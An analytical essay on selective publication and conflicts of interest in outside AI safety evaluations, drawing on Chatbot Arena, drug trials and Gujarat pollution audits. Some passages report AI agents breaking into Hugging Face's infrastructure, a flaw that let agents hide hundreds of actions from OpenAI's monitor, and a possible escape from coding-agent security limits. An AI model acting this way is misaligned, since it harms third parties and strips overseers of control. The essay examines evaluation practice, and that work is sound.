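Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena under false names and published only their preferred variant's score. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected random contests from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's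 total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models do not always identify their makers correctly.

Meta's gain is unknown because the private scores are not public, but Singh and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty, which are hard to reconcile. The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9. A 100-point gain from ten variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from twenty implies about 27.

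LMArena, the site's operator, criticized this weakness in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that their original plot was unrelated to real scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark.

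Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted the same model twice, without telling the operator, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The margins in the experiment were roughly 20 points either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two scores for one model is about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 is about 21 points too high. LMArena's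 figure of 11 points would imply errors about half as large, which more votes per model could produce. On either estimate, luck alone adds well under 100 points, though a developer whose variants really differ would gain more.

LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after release. The public model collects new votes that had no part in its selection, so the part of its score that came from luck fades and only a real advantage remains. Safety evaluations seldom have this protection. An outside evaluator often tests a model once, before release, and its clean report stays in the system card unchanged, no matter how many other reports the developer could choose from. The effect of selection then lasts until someone tests the released model again.

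Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They said Cohere had tested no private variants there before their experiment, for which it submitted four. LMArena, defending its own product, said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, counting image models, which was more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

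The researchers asked the operator to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per developer. They also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch. The policy that LMArena (2025) issued in September instead stated that all developers may test several variants before release. It also marks the score of any model that developers first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. The operator had earlier proposed this mark only for cases with more than ten variants in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but does not specify how many votes are enough.

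The operator, now called Arena, sets out its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). It still gives the results of private tests only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. New votes therefore correct lucky scores, but the number of private attempts stays hidden. That may be good enough for a ranking, but readers of a safety evaluation with no comparable supply of new evidence would need to know how many attempts were made.

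The tested version of Llama 4 also differed from the one people use. In April 2025 the operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena now requires a developer seeking a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

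In October 2026, Arena launched an "Alignment Index", which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have completed a task, among other failures, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If developers can test private variants against this index too, they will be able to select among safety results in the same way.

### Antidepressant trials

In medicine, researchers have been able to compare the published record with a nearly complete one. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that went badly. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues searched the medical journals for each of the 74 trials in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants. The trials included 12,564 patients.

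| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the published trials than in the full set, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. When Turner and colleagues combined all the FDA's data, the drugs still worked better than a placebo, so the selection exaggerated a real effect.

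Missing trials account for only part of the distortion. Journals also presented 11 trials as positive when the FDA had judged them negative or questionable. If the 23 missing trials had been published with accurate conclusions and nothing else had changed, 49 of the 74 published trials (66%) would still have looked positive. An AI developer that disclosed every outside evaluation but wrote all the summaries itself could mislead readers in the same way.

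Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or the journals had rejected them. They could still measure the gap because the FDA had a list of the trials and its own judgement of each. A similar study of AI evaluations would need equivalent records.

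## Does being chosen by the developer change what an evaluator reports?

Publishing every report corrects for selective publication only if evaluators write the same report whoever hires them. An evaluator that wants more work from a developer, or early access to its next model, might test less hard, phrase a finding more gently or draw a milder conclusion, which would bias even the full record.

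An evaluator that turns unfavourable findings into clean reports can mislead readers about as much as a developer that selects among honest reports. In the worked example, the chance that the model is hazardous is 16% after a clean report from one honest evaluator. The chance is 24% if that evaluator turns half of its unfavourable findings into clean reports, and 25% if the developer instead picks a clean report from three honest evaluators.

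An evaluator could make a model look weaker without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing a smaller computing budget, which had that effect in AISI's simulated cyberattack. Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators soften their work in this way. The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, set up a system of outside audits because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for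 an inaccurate report.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

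The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this type of audit, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool in the first year, whatever they reported.
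- Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors had also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

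False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules but did not stop. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, while re-checks found only 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors. In the smaller sample that also had re-checks, the within-firm estimate points the same way but is not statistically significant.

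Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

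The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

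The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of any one part, including taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Accuracy pay may have had its own effect, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that pay began. But the whole group started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

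Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose the assignments. J-PAL, the four economists' research centre, describes the change in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The case study also attributes a 28% cut in air and water emissions to the experiment, which is more than the journal article supports for air.

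The bias could be smaller in AI evaluation than in these audits. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work, and their reports went to a regulator that barely read them. AI evaluators are few, and when they publish, other experts can criticise their methods. But the bias could also be larger, because a pollution reading can be checked by taking it again, while an AI evaluator makes many choices about methods and wording that no simple re-check would expose.

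Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they also depend on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Ties between AI evaluators and developers

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that independent evaluators have a basic conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Evaluators can have other ties to a developer even when it pays them nothing.

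METR takes no payment from AI companies and, according to its website, cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from foundations and individuals, with some from AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It relies on free use of developers' models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it could lose access. When the Alignment Forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* appeared, developers had given METR non-public access without formally committing to it. METR now works much more closely with Anthropic, with METR staff inside the company, so it has more to lose if the relationship goes badly.

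Some of METR's ties to AI companies are personal. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. In one project, people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. These ties could make METR more lenient, but they aren't evidence that it has changed a finding.

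In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, would provide embedded evaluators. According to NPR, Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. A harsh evaluation could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. When NPR asked about this conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to the companies' press releases, which did not address it.

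The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same month, would exclude an embedded evaluator that has "other significant commercial business" with a frontier developer. Whether Accenture's work for Anthropic counts as significant depends on its value. It would also help to know whether the people who run the commercial side have any say over the evaluators' pay or conclusions.

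Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is tied to a competitor of the company under test. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. This account comes from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* by Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic who links to the companies' own announcements. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake.

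If Anthropic still holds its investment in Goodfire, the direction of any bias is unclear. Goodfire might be harder on OpenAI to please an investor, or easier on OpenAI to keep working with it. OpenAI might also worry about confidential information reaching a competitor. None of this is evidence that Goodfire's work has been affected, but readers of its findings should know about the investment.

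People also move between developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman reports that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. He links to the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself. In his other examples, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant co-wrote another organisation's evaluation of GPT-4o.

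In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also found shared people and funders among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. That may narrow the range of views among evaluators. But funders who worry about catastrophe are at least as likely to encourage alarming findings as reassuring ones, so this funding doesn't by itself suggest leniency towards developers.

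### Arguments for tolerating some ties

Barring evaluators with any tie to the developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in a small field have probably crossed paths during their careers. Former employees of a developer know how it trains and deploys its models, which helps them find weaknesses that an outsider would miss.

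This argument is stronger for past ties than for present ones. A former employee who still holds shares, or an evaluator negotiating a job, can gain personally from a good result. A team can often use such a person's knowledge without giving them a say in the conclusion. Bak-Coleman describes such a rule for American heart-disease guidelines, under which panel members with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

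Evaluators also have reputations to protect. If an evaluator calls a model safe and the model then causes serious harm, other developers and the public may stop trusting that evaluator's reports. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old system. They add that reputation works better in markets with few firms, as in AI evaluation. But they also say recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

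A reputation for strictness helps an evaluator attract developers that want a credible report, but a developer that only wants to say a test took place may prefer a lenient evaluator. An evaluator's mistake also damages its reputation only if somebody discovers it, which may never happen if no one else gets to test the same version of the model.

The published record includes findings that developers would not have welcomed. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR argued that a survey on how people used the model was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR staff were working inside Anthropic by October, so the criticism did not end the relationship. Apollo's advice against deploying an early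 version of Claude Opus 4 did not end its work with Anthropic either.

These cases show that evaluators sometimes criticise the companies they depend on. They are weaker evidence of how often evaluators hold back, because a softened finding looks like an ordinary one. METR is also an unusual case because it takes no fee and has sometimes had the right to publish without the developer's approval. An evaluator that relies on contract income and needs approval to publish has more reason to be cautious.

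Working with the same developer repeatedly can also improve the tests. An evaluator that knows a company's systems spends less of a short access period on setup and can compare a new model with earlier ones using the same methods. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books. If someone other than the developer decided how long an evaluator stayed, the evaluator could keep the benefit of experience without depending on the developer's goodwill.

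### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Readers' ignorance of the tie | The tie and its effect on the evaluator |
| Fees that do not depend on findings | Payment for a favourable result | The wish for another contract or further access |
| Pooled funding | The developer's control over the fee | Shopping, if the developer still chooses the evaluator |
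| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to choose or replace the evaluator | The developer's control over access, and personal ties |
| Government testing | Fees and the evaluator's other business | Political pressure, and dependence on access where no law requires it |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but readers still don't know how far to discount a report. It was common knowledge in Gujarat that plants paid their auditors, and the regulator responded by treating its review of the reports as a formality. Disclosure is more useful where someone can act on it, for example by removing someone with a conflict of interest from the team or asking another evaluator to repeat the test.

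A fee that doesn't depend on the findings prevents a developer from buying a result outright. OpenAI says it pays its assessors this way, and the AI Evaluator Forum makes it a minimum condition. But if the developer decides after each report whether to hire the evaluator again, the evaluator's future income can still depend on what it finds. A contract that covers several models and that the developer cannot end because of a finding would reduce this dependence.

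*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund. Large developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

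Letting the fund choose the evaluators is essential because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, plants would still have had a reason to shop for favourable auditors if the pool had paid the auditors but the plants had chosen them. The fund would still rely on industry money, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, should start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessments could stop paying.

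Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same work. Only a few organisations may be able to test a model for biological risks, and choosing at random from a pool that included weak evaluators could produce worthless reports. The body that assigns evaluators would first have to decide who is competent for each risk, and then exclude those with serious conflicts of interest. The developer could object to an evaluator, for example because a competitor owns part of it, but would have to give that body its reasons.

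Assigning evaluators also works only if companies have to let them in. Gujarat could close a plant that filed no audit, or cut off its water and electricity, yet about three in ten plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. Some of these had closed or turned out not to need an audit, but the researchers' data suggest that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

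None of the AI remedies in the table includes re-checks, which were part of the Gujarat package. In AI, a second evaluator could repeat a random share of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. This would be easier in one respect than re-checking a factory, whose emissions change from week to week, but the developer would have to keep the copy and give the second evaluator the same access. Re-checks would reveal false or careless results, but to detect a lenient choice of tests, the second evaluator would also need to be free to design its own.

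Government testers avoid the most direct financial pressure, but they may still need the developer's cooperation. Governments can also withhold results, as with the unpublished NIST exercise. Public inspection doesn't guarantee good enforcement either. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because the state's own inspectors appeared to be failing.

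## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An evaluator's right to publish an unfavourable finding depends on the contract under which the developer grants access. Few of these contracts are public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from excerpts, press reports and the notes evaluators attach to their own work.

### Four contract terms

If the evaluator in the hypothetical pathogen test finds that the model gave dangerous help, what the public learns depends on which of four terms the contract contains.

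A developer with the right to approve the whole report has editorial control. It can refuse publication or withhold approval until the evaluator changes the wording. This lets it hide the finding, the reasons for it and, if the contract is confidential, the fact that anyone ran the test.

Under a narrower term, the evaluator needs the developer's consent only to publish confidential information. The evaluator could report that the model gave dangerous help but might have to leave out the transcripts. What the evaluator can publish then depends on how the contract defines "confidential". The definition in OpenAI's published contract excerpts covers the evaluator's own work product and the outputs of unreleased models, which makes the consent requirement much like a requirement that the developer approve the whole report.

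A developer can also block publication under a consent clause by never answering. A time-limited redaction right prevents this by giving the developer a set period to name passages for removal, after which the evaluator may publish the rest. The developer can still remove the evidence behind a finding. If the period runs past the model's release date, customers will be using the model before they can read the report.

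The fourth term is the evaluator's right to say that the developer removed something. The evaluator reveals none of the missing material, but the developer cannot pass off a cut report as complete. Stronger versions also let the evaluator describe what kind of evidence is missing and say whether the conclusions depend on it. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the developer removed a server address or the main result.

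METR had editorial freedom over its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 but needed companies' consent to use their non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which could then approve the use of that evidence, according to METR's posts as they appear in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

### Public promises and private talks

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, from May, lists what a good report should contain, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns",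 but does not address who decides what those concerns cover.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September is more specific. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have:

- full editorial control, and independence from the companies they assess;
- colleagues from several other evaluation organisations, and freedom to describe where their conclusions differ from each other's and from the company's;
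- the right to publish their methods, findings, evidence, access and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process, and to speak directly to the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, if their conclusions are unflattering;
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

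The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. It does not give a number of days. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which would benefit from these terms.

Reuters then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been asking for much more control than their public statements suggested. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters did not report what had changed, or any similar change at OpenAI.

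Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It said that with new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work and build a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

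These replies contradict less of the account than they seem to. Anthropic denied that it seeks such control in every case but confirmed that it keeps it in some. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports, but a consent clause with a wide definition of confidential information could have nearly the same effect. Reuters saw one existing contract under which an evaluator cannot publish confidential information without the company's consent. The claim that both companies wanted strict control until 5 October rests on the two unnamed people.

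Anthropic has a reason to treat new firms differently, since a team that does not know its systems is more likely to misread the data or accidentally reveal a secret. But a new firm has the least power to resist a request for changes, and a developer that wanted a more lenient evaluator would have to turn to a firm it had not used before. Reuters did not report a limit on how long a firm counts as new. When Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it can approve or refuse Faculty's reports.

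Both companies also worried that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, even though evaluators take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved receive details of unreleased models, for which they use codenames. Yet METR's *Updates* also records two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

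However, a company does not need editorial control to prevent leaks. Supervision, secure devices and limits on later work address the risk that an employee will take a secret to a competitor, and a right to redact is enough to keep secrets out of the report. A right to approve the whole text also lets the company block conclusions it does not like.

### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published their report in August.

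The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. A right to disclose redactions would not have helped, because evidence they never received would not have been in the report for OpenAI to redact.

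OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. OpenAI gave Reuters a general explanation, saying that it removes confidential information as standard practice.

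A change made in response to a developer's comments is not necessarily a concession, because comments can correct mistakes. But METR and Redwood also disclosed that a wish not to deter developers from inviting in outside evaluators after a serious incident had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This is rare direct evidence that an evaluator's wish for future access can affect how it writes, though it does not show that they weakened a finding. The pressure they described would exist even under a contract that gave OpenAI no rights over the text.

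The same two organisations had weaker terms in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told the organisations it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified the fixes.

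OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed to this arrangement and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. A detailed account of a flaw could help an attacker, which is a good reason to publish less, but that risk does not explain why the evaluators could not say whether OpenAI had cut anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

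### The study of acceleration at Anthropic

Some redactions make little difference. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out of its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI, with significant uncertainty.

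METR had Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but not its detailed description of the data or some of its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,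 such as shortages of computing power or data, that might slow progress.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. This is a serious limitation, because another expert might have read the redacted evidence differently. METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the published one. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the redacted evidence.

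Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a fuller defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said it was still assessing the arguments.

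The roadmap argument is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous. But applying it will tend to redact the most worrying findings most heavily, since the best evidence that a developer has learned to speed up its research is also what its rivals would most like to read. Anthropic alone decided which passages the argument covered. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later the same month, so it had a financial interest in what the report contained, although there is no evidence that this influenced the redactions.

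Anthropic's right to redact did not let it suppress criticism. METR had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and published its view that the public version, overall, understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) sets out the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI was speeding up the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, and only someone who had seen both versions could show how much it left out.

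METR had done a similar comparison in October 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. An outside reader of both drafts can judge whether the cuts are justified without making the redacted material public. But this works only if there is a fuller draft to compare. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal evidence that it summarised but did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

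### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord of September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

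Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives its publication terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

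An extra rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's staff. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and error, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report.

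OpenAI's control over who may talk to the assessors may matter more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She and others thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

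OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

The publication terms have improved since the summer, at least for Apollo.

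| Engagement | What the developer may keep out | What the evaluator may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August 2026 | The full report, and sensitive information in the summary | Nothing independently about the redactions |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
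| Apollo, embedded at OpenAI from November 2026 | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | The effect of redactions, and any refusal to confirm a statement |

None of the three contracts gives the evaluator as much freedom to publish as the open letter proposes. The letter would limit redactions to those protecting critical interests, whereas Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. Apollo's terms exclude redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI may still ask for an unfavourable passage to be removed if it is also confidential.

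### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to settle such questions in advance with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR (2025) lists it among the standards its staff contributed to. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with a report. SecureBio has explained how it applies each of the standard's five parts.

Like AISI, SecureBio asks developers for access to both a version of the model close to the one customers will use and a version without safeguards. It states in its reports which versions it had. The standard cannot make a developer grant these requests, so in practice it makes the evaluator disclose a refusal.

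AEF-1 requires that the company under test has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a draft so they can identify confidential business information. SecureBio has no such control over the developer's system card.

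A SecureBio report gives the tests, tools, settings, results and period of access. But SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks secret from developers and gives them only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model on the questions it got wrong.

SecureBio decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish by using a set of topics that models should refuse to discuss, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. It also removes protected intellectual property, but developers are not allowed to use redaction to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

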